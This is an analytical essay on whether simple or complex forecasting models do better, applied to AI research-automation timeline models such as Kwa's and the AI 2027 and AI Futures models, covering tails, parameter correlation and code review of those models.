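For decades, researchers in business, economics and psychology have compared simple and complex forecasts with what happened, and most of their results favour simple methods. Whether those results help anyone choose between a timeline model with 8 parameters and one with 33 depends on what the researchers counted as simple and what they were forecasting.

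### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. They spent more than two years asking for evidence that complexity improves accuracy under some conditions, and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity.

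"Simple Versus Complex Forecasting" calls a method simple, however many variables it has, if the people who use its forecasts can explain how it works, how it represents earlier knowledge, how its parts fit together and how its forecasts help them decide. One of the paper's simple methods is a model of US presidential elections that gives 27 variables equal weight. Its errors were 29% smaller than those of the best of the nine regression models that supplied the variables. Another is role-play. People acting out eight conflicts predicted the parties' decisions with 47% less error than experts using game theory.

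By this definition, a model's simplicity depends on whether a person understands its parts, so a 33-parameter model could be simple for one person and an 8-parameter model complex for another. Green and Armstrong even recommend breaking a problem into parts when there is good information about each part and different causes affect each one. In a study of traffic accidents, separate models for urban and other roads improved the forecasts in 76% to 85% of 63 comparisons. Green and Armstrong are warier of multiplying parts together, as timeline models do with compute and software efficiency, because the errors can multiply too.

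The 27% figure is rough. Green and Armstrong judged which methods were simple themselves, and they call their assessments crude. Researchers behind one study of neural networks disagreed with how Green and Armstrong had analysed it. Several comparisons also set simple methods against the average of many complex ones, and anyone who could tell in advance which complex method was best would have beaten that average. Green and Armstrong think the comparisons are instead biased against simple methods, because many of those tested weren't the best available.

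### The Makridakis competitions

Nearly two-thirds of the 97 comparisons concern extrapolation. Some of the largest tests of extrapolation come from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Competitors forecast many time series, such as monthly sales, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened.

The simplest entry predicts that the next value will equal the last one, after adjusting for the time of year. Exponential smoothing, which is only slightly more complex, averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The table shows Green and Armstrong's calculations of how such methods did in the first three competitions.

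| Competition | Complex methods | Average error of the simple methods |
|---|---|---|
| First (results published 1982) | 16 | 34% lower |
| M2 (1993) | 7, including 5 expert forecasters | 27% lower |
| M3 (2000) | 17 | Almost 1% lower |

Green and Armstrong think the gap shrank because competitors had learned from the earlier results. More of them entered simple methods, and fewer entered the complex ones that had failed badly.

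Neural networks did poorly at first. In a competition with results published in 2011, 22 neural-network methods forecast up to 111 monthly series, and the typical one was 4% less accurate than assuming no change.

Slawek Smyl won M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. His errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of a benchmark that averaged simple smoothing methods, but the entries that used machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark. In M5, held in 2020, competitors forecast Walmart's sales in about 43,000 related series. Most of the leading entries used machine learning, mainly large collections of decision trees. The winner's errors were more than 20% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

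The number of related series largely explains the change. A neural network has far too many parameters to estimate from one short series, but it can learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a holiday or a price cut, and apply this to each one. Green and Armstrong wrote in 2015 that, as far as they knew, the need for complexity had not arisen. The M4 and M5 results superseded that conclusion, but they don't support a detailed timeline model, because AI has only one history to learn from.

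Armstrong, Green and a colleague had also proposed a "golden rule" that forecasters should be conservative, with a checklist of 28 guidelines. In *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), Fildes and Petropoulos accepted the main ideas but argued that forecasters shouldn't apply the rule automatically, because no extrapolation method suits every problem.

### Why equal weights can beat fitted ones

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared regression weights with equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. To use equal weights, he first put all the predictors on a common scale and made sure that each counted in the right direction.

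The table gives three of his examples. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The last column shows how regression did on cases not used to set its weights.

| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 predictors | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 predictors | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
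| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 predictors | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression in the two smaller studies and worse in the study of 861 patients. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases. The patient study had 78 observations per predictor and the Illinois study had 9. The Oregon study had 37, but Dawes fitted the weights to half the sample, or about 18 per predictor.

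A small calculation shows why crude weights can win. Take ten unrelated predictors on a common scale, with true weights that each differ from their average by 0.1. Using the average for all of them adds a bias of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 to the expected squared error, however many observations there are. Estimating ten separate weights from *n* observations adds variance of roughly 10/*n* instead, if the noise has a variance of 1. That is 0.2 with 50 observations, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. So equal weights win below about 100 observations and fitted weights win above that. (The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the average weight.)

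A weighted sum also gives almost the same predictions when its weights are near the best ones, which Dawes calls a flat maximum. Even if X and Y are unrelated, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

Timeline models are much more sensitive to their parameter values. Moving 1/v from one end of Kwa's range to the other changes the date in the earlier hand calculation by more than five years. Dawes also measures success differently, by correlation, which is high when a formula ranks cases correctly, even if all its predictions are too high. That suits an admissions committee, which needs to rank applicants. A timeline model forecasts a single date, so there are no cases to rank, and a model that is five years early has failed even if it puts every input in the right order of importance.

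His results on human judges are more relevant. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining what they see. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they recorded did. This supports writing down some kind of model instead of relying on an impression of when AI will automate research.

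These studies also give some reason for caution about adjusting a model's output by feel. But their judges and formulas used the same information, whereas timeline forecasters adjust mostly for things their models leave out. Critics told Dawes that his outcomes were all short-term and that the results might differ for distant ones. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas' predictions should get worse faster than people's.

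### Pindyck's charge against climate models

Climate economists often can't wait for outcomes either. They use integrated assessment models, which connect economic activity, emissions, temperature and damage. The US government has used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

Robert Pindyck called such models "close to useless" for policy analysis in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he said that description was generous, because the models also give policymakers an illusion of precision. He contrasts William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 a ton with Nicholas Stern's analysis, which implied more than $200. Nordhaus and Stern used different models, but most of the gap came from the discount rate, which sets how much less future damage counts than present damage.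 For example, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only $8 at 5%.

The shape of the damage curve is just as hard to justify. Nordhaus's model makes damage depend on the square of the temperature increase, and Pindyck sees no theory or data that would rule out the cube. If both versions give a loss of 2% of output at 3 degrees of warming, then at 6 degrees the squared version gives about 7.5% and the cubed version gives 14%.

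Some modellers respond with Monte Carlo simulations. Pindyck argues that people learn nothing from these, because the distributions for the parameters are as arbitrary as the equations. He had earlier tried three distributions for future temperature with the same mean and variance, and they gave very different estimates of the value of preventing the warming.

He suggests instead asking a range of experts for a few numbers. They might say that in 50 years there is a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall, for an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emission cuts needed to avoid it gives a social cost of carbon. The answer still depends on the discount rate, but it is easy to see which inputs produced it.

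Pindyck also gives an example of a simple approach going wrong. In the 1970s, the "Limits to Growth" models predicted that the world economy would decline as it ran out of resources. They impressed the public partly because they needed a computer to run, but Pindyck considers them quite simple and says they left out basic economics. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes.

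Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, defend using these models, mainly because governments need a number. A US agency gave no value to cutting greenhouse gases in its fuel economy rules, arguing that estimates varied too widely, which had the same effect as setting the value to zero. In 2008, a federal court ruled that the value was "certainly not zero".

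They also describe how the government handled the uncertainty. For each of three discount rates, it did 150,000 runs, with 10,000 for each combination of three models and five scenarios. In the 2016 results, the estimated social cost of carbon for emissions in 2020 was nearly four times as high at a discount rate of 3% as at 5%, so readers can see how much the rate matters. Metcalf and Stock also found the differences between the three models striking, whereas Pindyck considers the choice of model largely irrelevant.

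*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and concluded that the models were the best tool available. One of its five criteria was whether courts would see the method as arbitrary or politically motivated. That criterion matters a great deal to a regulator, but meeting it isn't evidence of accuracy, and neither side in this dispute has much evidence of accuracy.

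Part of Pindyck's criticism applies to AI timelines. The choice of β and 1/v nearly determines the date in Kwa's model, just as the choice of discount rate nearly determines the social cost of carbon. But better data could narrow the range for β and 1/v, while measurement alone can't settle the discount rate, which depends partly on the ethical question of how much future people's welfare should count. The top of the automation curve is more like the damage from 6 degrees of warming, because in both cases all the observations come from lower levels.

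### Does more detail make a model less certain?

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when modellers add detail without data to test it. They varied the uncertain parameters and measured the spread of the results relative to the average result. Then they calculated how much of the variance came from each parameter alone and how much from interactions, where one parameter's effect depends on another's value.

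Interactions between parameters can add a lot of uncertainty to a model's result. Suppose five independent parameters each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a model adds them, the standard deviation of the result is 22% of its mean. If the model multiplies them, the standard deviation is 143% of the mean, and interactions account for 39% of the variance.

Puy and colleagues tested this on more than two million artificial models, built from 13 kinds of curve with random interactions. The spread tended to grow when they added both parameters and interactions. Adding interactions widened it even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Extra parameters didn't necessarily widen it if the interactions stayed limited.

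They found similar effects in working models. One model tracks radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock to people's drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one at the first stage to six at the last, and the spread of estimates grows most when the material enters the rock. They suggest that regulators should therefore limit how much radioactivity leaves the buffer, which the model can estimate better than the dose people receive. In a set of epidemic models, adding vaccination to the basic version hardly changed the spread of estimates, but adding several vaccination strategies made it considerably wider in the later part of the simulation.

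Their irrigation example shows a risk of simple models. There are about 50 formulas for one step in estimating how much water a crop needs, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two. A model that uses only one formula gives a fairly narrow range. When Puy and colleagues had their simulation pick one of the two at random, the range became much wider. The narrower range came from the modeller's choice of formula, not from extra evidence. A timeline modeller who uses only one automation curve also gets a narrower range without having more evidence.

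The inputs to Kwa's small model interact too. In the hand calculation, cutting the growth of effective compute from 13-fold to 3.6-fold a year would delay 99% automation by about three years at the low end of his range for 1/v and by about eight years at the high end.

Puy and colleagues measured the spread of models' estimates, not their accuracy, so their results don't show that simple models forecast better. A wide range may accurately reflect what people know. Puy and colleagues advise modellers to check how much the spread grows each time they add a mechanism, and to ask whether the mechanism is worth the added spread for the model's purpose.

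### What carries over to AI timelines

The first M competition tested forecasts up to 18 months ahead on about a thousand series. With that much feedback, researchers can drop methods that fail. The automation of AI research will happen at most once, and it lies beyond the range of the data. The 27% higher error of complex methods in Green and Armstrong's review is therefore not a good reason to expect the same gap between a 33-parameter timeline model and an 8-parameter one.

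The competitions are a better guide to the next year of AI progress than to later years. METR's time-horizon trend resembles the series in these competitions, and simple methods do well at extending such series by a year. Extending the trend to 2032 is harder to defend, because by then AI may be doing much of the research that produces it.

Forecasters can't safely borrow specific rules of thumb either. Green and Armstrong recommend flattening a trend when it is uncertain. Following that advice in early 2024 would have moved a forecast of time horizon in the wrong direction, because the trend sped up.

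The argument about scarce data does apply to AI timelines, because it depends on statistics and not on how sales or grades behave. If 90 students are too few to estimate ten weights, a few dozen AI systems are too few to estimate many parameters of a curve. This is a reason against fitting that many parameters to the data, but not against giving them wide ranges.

Understanding a model matters more for AI timelines than for sales. A retailer soon finds out that a forecast was wrong, even if nobody knows why. When the outcome is years away, most mistakes are found only if someone reads the equations and objects, as happened with the *AI 2027* model. Green and Armstrong describe a large firm that bought an expensive advertising model that came with training courses, but none of the analysts they describe could explain how it worked, so those analysts wouldn't have been able to spot an error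 in it.

Green and Armstrong also cite a review of 209 studies which suggests that forecasters can't rely on complicated ways of combining forecasts to beat a simple average. Unequal weights make sense when there is evidence about which method has done best, but timeline models don't yet have much of a record. Equal weights would be easier to justify than the AI Futures Project's extra weight on uplift, though the change would hardly matter while its three versions give similar dates. No choice of weights would correct a mistake that all three versions share, such as a wrong assumption about how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

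## How does detail change the uncertainty and the tails?

Adding a mechanism to a timeline model can make its forecast wider or narrower. Puy and colleagues found that interactions between parameters usually widen the range of a model's results. But dividing the wait for a milestone into stages often makes the forecast narrower. Either way, the largest changes are usually in the tails, the unlikely dates at the early and late ends of the distribution.

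### Factors that multiply

Suppose a forecaster estimates the effective compute a milestone requires by multiplying several independent factors. Each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and has about a two-in-three chance of lying between its median divided by 1.5 and 1.5 times its median.

With two such factors, the 90th percentile of the product is 2.1 times the median, and with eight it is 4.3 times. The spread of the product's logarithm grows with the square root of the number of factors, so quadrupling the number of factors doubles the spread.

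The next table converts this into time. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at Kwa's rates for January 2026, and the last column shows a much slower case.

| Number of factors | 90th percentile divided by median | Extra wait at 13-fold growth a year | Extra wait at 2-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 months | 13 months |
| 8 | 4.3 | 7 months | 2.1 years |
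| 33 | 20 | 14 months | 4.3 years |

When growth is fast, a large error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about a year. The same error moves the date further if growth has slowed by the time AI gets close to the milestone, which is one reason timeline forecasts have long late tails. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, and it replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might widen it. Slower progress would push the milestone into years when compute and staff grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty would cover more calendar time.

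Some parameters multiply the wait itself. In Kwa's model with constant growth, the wait is proportional to 1/v, the slowness of automation, so multiplying 1/v by 1.5 also multiplies the wait by 1.5. If eight factors like those above all multiplied the wait, a forecast with a median wait of five years would have a 90th percentile of almost 22 years.

*Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) describes an "uncertainty cascade", in which each addition to a model brings new parameters with their own errors. But extra factors don't always add uncertainty. A forecaster who knows that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year might split this growth into contributions from staff, compute and accumulated knowledge. Drawing the three contributions independently would produce many simulations with threefold or ninefold growth, which the forecaster already knows is wrong. The forecaster can avoid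 this by keeping only the combinations that give fivefold growth. Kwa's model similarly fixes the growth rate for January 2026, so his uncertain exponents affect only what happens afterwards.

### Stages that add

A forecaster might expect a wait to last ten years, with a standard deviation of five. The forecaster could then split it into five stages, each expected to last two years with a standard deviation of one. The relative uncertainty of each stage is the same as that of the original wait, with a standard deviation equal to half the expected length. But if the stages are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √5, or about 2.2 years, because stages that finish early offset others that run late.

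If the totals follow a bell curve, the chance of waiting more than 15 years falls from 16% to about 1%, even though the forecaster has only described the same wait in more detail and has learned nothing new about AI.

Correlation between the stages undoes this. If every pair of stages has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the total is 5 + 20*r*, because five stages form ten pairs and each pair adds 2*r*.

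| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of more than 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 years | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 years | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 years | 10% |
| 1 | 5 years | 16% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 between stages makes a very long wait more than four times as likely. Some correlation seems hard to avoid in AI research. A shortage of chips would slow every stage that needs experiments, and a forecaster who is too optimistic about one stage is probably too optimistic about the others.

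Models built from equations include some of this correlation automatically. In Kwa's model, each simulation draws one value of β, the rate at which software improvements get harder, and uses it throughout, so a high draw slows both the early and late stages. *AI 2027* instead forecasts takeoff by estimating the time from each milestone to the next separately, so forecasters have to decide how strongly the estimates should be correlated.

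In the AI Futures Project's December results, simulations that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to have fast takeoffs, which widens the range of dates for superintelligence. In 17% of all simulations, AI's research taste drove self-improvement at least as explosively as under the *AI 2027* takeoff model's median settings. The share was 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Early coding dates and fast takeoffs occur together because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after that milestone, and because the developers made AI's progress in coding and in research taste correlated.

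Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation has the right sign. He thinks that if automated coding arrives late, takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. Late starts would then come with short takeoffs, which would narrow the range of dates for superintelligence.

Splitting a forecast into stages also makes it easy to get the median wrong. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, gives a median of 2038.3 for the year when AI could automate 20% of the economy's tasks, and a median of 2.9 years from there to 100%. Adding the two gives early 2041, but the median for full automation in the same simulations is 2043.3. The sum is too early because the distributions are lopsided, and a few delays are far longer than the typical one. A forecaster who adds the most likely length of each stage will usually get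 a total that is too short.

### How a range cuts off a tail

A simple model's forecast can be narrow because its author excluded the values that would widen it. Kwa draws the automated fraction in January 2026 from a range of 0.25 to 0.5 and 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2. As in the earlier hand calculation, effective compute is assumed to keep growing 13-fold a year.

The fastest case starts at 50% automation with 1/v = 1.5. The log-odds of automation have to rise by 4.6, which takes 4.6 × 1.5/2.57 = 2.7 years and gives September 2028. The slowest case starts at 25% with 1/v = 4.2. The log-odds have to rise by 5.7, which takes 9.3 years and gives April 2035. With constant growth, every simulated date falls within those six and a half years.

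Some of the precision comes from giving an uncertain input a single value. Kwa says in his note for METR that estimates of algorithmic progress are still highly uncertain, but his model assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year in January 2026. With a range of threefold to tenfold, the fastest case would move to early 2028 and the slowest to August 2037.

The full model allows a wider span than the constant-growth calculation, because compute slows down after 2029 and β varies. If every uncertain parameter takes its fastest value, Kwa's equations give 99% automation in the second half of 2027. If every parameter takes its slowest value, they give a date around 2047. (These are illustrative calculations from his equations, like those in earlier sections.)

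However, the simulations almost never produce results near the slow end. Kwa draws five uncertain values independently from triangular distributions. If each triangle peaks in the middle of its range, each value has an 8% chance of falling in the slowest fifth, so the chance that all five do is about three in a million. That chance would be about one in 3,000 with flat distributions over the same ranges, and 8% with perfectly correlated triangular draws. Kwa's choice of independent triangular distributions therefore does as much to remove the late tail as the choice of ranges.

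Puy and Saltelli use geometry to explain why extreme combinations of parameter values deserve attention. If each parameter's range is one side of a box, the extreme combinations lie in the corners, outside the largest ball that fits in the box. The corners take up 21% of the box with two parameters (a circle in a square), 47% with three, and 99.7% with ten. Interactions between parameters tend to be strongest in the corners, so a modeller who tests only central values will get results that look more precise than they are.

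Timeline models run faster than the climate and water models that Puy and Saltelli have in mind. A forecaster can run one 10,000 times and get a reliable 90th percentile whether it has 8 parameters or 33. But the extra runs sample only the parameter ranges that someone has chosen. A graph can also leave out the results of extreme parameter combinations that the simulation did sample. Kwa's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter and draws the others at random, but it plots only the median date, so it doesn't show how late the dates from the slow combinations are.

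Soon after the note came out, Lifland objected that the model was implausibly confident that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040. Kwa agreed that his own view was more uncertain than the model's output, though he had no carefully considered probabilities to offer. The equations support Lifland's objection. Setting a single parameter to its slowest value, with the others near the middle, isn't enough to push the date past 2040, so only simulations that draw several slow values at once go beyond it.

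Kwa didn't think he should widen the ranges to match his personal view. He argued that if the two disagree, the model probably leaves something out, and the modeller has to decide whether it is worth including. This is a good reason not to adjust 1/v until the answer looks suitably uncertain, since the parameter would then no longer describe the speed of automation. But the unadjusted spread of dates measures only the uncertainty in five numbers, so it is a mistake to quote it as the probability that AI research will be automated before 2040.

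### From 2028 to 2049

The AI Futures Model has the opposite problem. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that sets how much harder or easier each time-horizon doubling is than the last can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date assumes that every doubling is equally hard.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Suppose the Automated Coder needs a time horizon of 125 working years, Lifland's median, and the horizon starts at half an hour. It then has to double about 19 times. If every doubling is equally hard, AI developers must make 19 times as much progress as the first doubling takes. If each is 10% easier than the one before, they need only 8.6 times as much, and if each is 5% harder, about 30 times. In the slower cases, the last doublings also fall in years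 when compute and staff grow slowly, so the dates move even further apart.

The size of the effect depends on the other parameters. When Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last and left his other settings unchanged, he got 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI systems, he got 2030. A reader who tried the same change on the model's website got 2042. Assuming exponential growth in time horizon has therefore produced dates from 2030 to 2049.

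Kwa presents the 21-year swing as a fault. One commenter on his note objected that he was treating precision as a virtue in itself, and that an accurate model should give a wide range if the future is that uncertain. The commenter also argued that people tend to take a narrow forecast at face value, so it is safer to show the uncertainty in the model's output than to leave it in assumptions that few readers will examine.

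Kwa accepted that some uncertainty can't be removed, but he objected that the AI Futures Model predicts automation from time horizon when the relationship between the two is not well understood. Researchers could avoid that step by collecting data on uplift. The commenter asked whether the wide range should stay until someone had collected that data. Kwa answered that he already had a guess for uplift, a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.5, and that it was no less grounded than the idea that a 125-year horizon is just enough to automate coding.

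The wide range seems to be an accurate description of what time-horizon data can show. Several curves fit METR's measurements about equally well but reach very long horizons years apart, and removing the parameter would have hidden that disagreement. However, a forecast should use all the available evidence, and uplift figures from 2026 make the slowest cases look less likely. Keeping 2049 as a serious possibility only because time-horizon data can't exclude it would be a defect. The AI Futures Project partly addressed this in August by giving more weight to uplift.

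Kwa's alternative also leaves later progress uncertain. He said in the same discussion that the remaining question is whether automation will continue along a logistic curve, with later tasks about as easy to automate as the trend so far suggests. The detailed model has a parameter for a similar question, with a range that readers can criticise. Kwa's equation assumes an answer, so this uncertainty doesn't widen his model's spread of dates.

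The 21-year swing comes from moving one parameter across its plausible values. It is not a probability range, and the values at the ends may be much less likely than those in the middle.

### Adjusting the forecast outside the model

Forecasters who know that a model's range is too narrow can widen it afterwards. Lifland's adjustments in December 2025 moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, but moved the 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085. His adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027.

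The resulting distribution is very lopsided, with the 10th percentile five years before the median and the 90th more than 52 years after it. The median alone doesn't show that Lifland put a one-in-ten chance on people still writing some of the code at AI companies in 2085.

Lifland had some experience to support his allowance for unknown mistakes in the model. The *AI 2027* model gave him a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had set his own median at 2030, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked better. He made a smaller correction to the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly. One earlier success suggests that such a correction should move the forecast later, but it is weak evidence for how much later.

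Kokotajlo, using the same model with his own parameters, kept his median and widened both tails. He gave a 9% chance that events would become extremely fast-moving by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland expected the model's unknown faults to make the true date later on average, while Kokotajlo mostly took them as a reason to be less sure in both directions, although he also leaned somewhat towards later dates.

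Other modellers also distinguish a model's output from their own opinion. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, an older forecast that extrapolates trends in compute and algorithms, gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI describes the model as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict, and warns that the result is not the authors' all-things-considered view.

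Readers can't check these adjustments the way they can check a parameter, because no equation produces a figure like 2085. But a forecaster who refused to adjust would be claiming that the model contains no important mistakes, which neither Lifland nor Kwa believes.

### Why "never" escapes the simulation

Drawing parameters at random tests different numbers in the same equations. The results leave out structural uncertainty, the possibility that the equations are wrong, unless the modeller adds alternative equations. In Kwa's model, compute keeps growing in every simulation, and enough effective compute brings automation arbitrarily close to 100%. Every simulation therefore eventually reaches 99% automation, so the model assigns zero probability to never reaching that level.

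The milestone might never be reached if automation levels off below 99%, or if a war or a lasting international ban stops the research. A forecaster may have good reasons to leave out a ban, as Kwa does by assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress, but the forecast is then conditional on that assumption. Comparing its late tail with one from a forecast that allows for bans would be misleading.

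*Monte Carlo analysis* gives more probability to very late dates. In the simulations with Davidson's parameter ranges, AI could automate the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of cases, and the results list the 90th percentile only as "≥ 2100". In the other 11%, AI might reach that point in 2105, in 2300 or never. The results page also gives a mean year of 2051.5 for full automation, but such a mean depends on what date the calculation assigns to those late cases. The median of 2043.3 would be the same whether they reached full automation in 2100 or never.

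A model's equations are also least reliable in the simulations that run longest. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's time-horizon data start in 2019, so by December 2025 that rule would have supported extrapolation until about 2032. Lifland's unadjusted 90th percentile of 2062 depends on the equations holding for 30 years after that. The group says it wouldn't confidently extrapolate the trend for 30 years, although some of its simulations run that long. The late tail in its results covers only one way AI could arrive late, in which progress is slow and the model stays correct for decades.

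### Averaging across models

Forecasters can represent structural uncertainty by using several models and giving each a weight. Suppose a timeline model's dates follow a bell curve with a median of 2032 and a 90th percentile of 2036. A forecaster gives this model a weight of 80% and gives the other 20% to the possibility that the milestone never arrives. The combined median is the date by which the milestone has a 62.5% chance of arriving under the original model, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That date falls in 2033. The combined forecast has no 90th percentile, because the total chance of arrival is only 80%.

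A 20% chance that the whole model is wrong and AI stalls thus delays the median by a year and leaves no 90th percentile, because the cumulative probability never reaches 90%. Lifland's adjustment also changes the middle modestly and the late tail greatly. Adding parameters to a model may therefore have little effect on its late tail. Refining the estimate of β might move the 90th percentile by a year or two, while raising the chance of a stall from 5% to 20% removes it.

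The uncertainty in a combined forecast depends on whether the forecaster averages the models' dates or their probabilities. Take two equally credible models, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years. Drawing a date independently from each and averaging the two gives a forecast centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of only 1.4 years, even though each model gives little probability to 2035. Averaging the probabilities for each year keeps both peaks and gives a standard deviation of 5.4 years, which better describes the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which model is right. This method also works when one model's output is "never", which can't be averaged with a date.

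A single program can do this by choosing an equation at random in each run, as Puy and colleagues did with two formulas for crops' water needs. For AI timelines, the obvious equation to vary is the automation curve. Of the five curves fitted earlier to guesses for 2025 and 2026, four reached 99% in spring 2028, autumn 2028, early 2030 and early 2037, and the fifth never did. Weighting them equally gives a median of early 2030, the same as Kwa's logistic curve alone, but also a 40% chance that automation doesn't reach 99% before 2037, including a 20% chance that it never does.

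Those percentages depend on the choice of curves. Two of the five give dates in 2028, so that year gets 40% of the weight. Removing one of those two would cut it to 25%. Adding a second curve with a low ceiling to the original five would raise the chance of "never" to a third. Weighting an equation is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a range for a parameter, with even less data to support it. Still, critics can dispute a stated weight of 20%, whereas the single curve in Kwa's model gives every alternative a weight of zero.

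Kwa suggested building additional simple models for cases in which AI takes a long time. One could assume that compute growth falls to 1.25-fold a year in 2029, which would put 99% automation in early 2037 with his other assumptions at their middle values. Another could cap automation. Each would be as easy to understand as the original, and a forecaster could combine them without fitting every possible future into one set of equations.

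## How can a timeline model be checked?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2032 yet, but people can look for mistakes in a model's code, run the model backwards to see what it implies about earlier years, and compare its short-term predictions with events. The *AI 2027* timeline model and its successors have had more of these checks than most timeline models.

### Reading the code

The *AI 2027* model had only about 300 lines of code. titotal compared the code with the published explanation and found several mismatches.

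One mismatch concerned RE-Bench, the research engineering benchmark in the more complicated method. The logistic curve in the explanation gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best human, but the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had entered. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first called the explanation a falsehood, then apologised after finding that one of its tables listed these ranges. But readers could still easily assume that the simulation used the curve.

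Another problem was a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder but hadn't been produced by the model. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the story, later posted versions with new AI systems added. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland said the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After plotting simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them. The new systems that landed near the curve therefore provided very little evidence about the model.

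titotal also ran the model backwards. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster, so the model set the speed of research at 1.1 in 2025 and increased it as AI improved. Followed back to 2022, the same equation gives a speed of about 0.6, when it should have been close to 1. By titotal's reckoning, the model therefore had research going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. (The rounded speeds would give 83%.) Further back, the speed falls towards 0.5, as if researchers without AI had once worked at half the speed of researchers without AI.

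Checking the list of parameters wouldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in the equation and 1.1 was a reasonable number for 2025. To get a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, titotal had to reduce the speedup from a superhuman coder to 1.17, which is barely a speedup.

The model also had smaller oddities. One later step assumed that time horizons were doubling every three months, although the model's own faster-than-exponential curve would have shortened the doubling time to little more than one month by then. The code also seemed to start each simulation on the current date, so the same calculation might give a different answer the next day.

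### What the authors accepted

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the criticism of the graph and paid titotal $500, partly for raising it. They also thought they should perhaps remove RE-Bench from the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon data.

They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The argument relied on AI companies releasing systems sooner after training than they used to. titotal pointed out that shorter delays support the opposite conclusion. If the delay shrinks from seven months to one, release dates bunch together, and progress looks faster than it was.

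They didn't accept that these faults overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They hadn't had time to study the criticism of the research speedup, which mostly concerned a version they had since replaced. Lifland later added that changes prompted by the critique might move their median significantly.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported a bug in how the old model filled in the speedup between the present and a superhuman coder, the part of the model that had failed the backward run. The bug accounted for about half the difference between the old and new models' estimates of early speedups. But titotal's summary of the model's faults didn't include the missing diminishing returns, so even a careful reader can miss an important assumption in 300 lines.

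### Was it the small size or the open code?

The critique would have been impossible without the code, because the written explanation contained almost no equations. But even with the code, titotal checked less as the model got more complicated. In the original model, titotal derived the final curves for the simple method but not for the complicated one. Lifland's revised version of June 2025, which also had public code, added pools of labour and a stock of past research. Most of the new equations weren't explained, and titotal didn't have the time or motivation to work through them.

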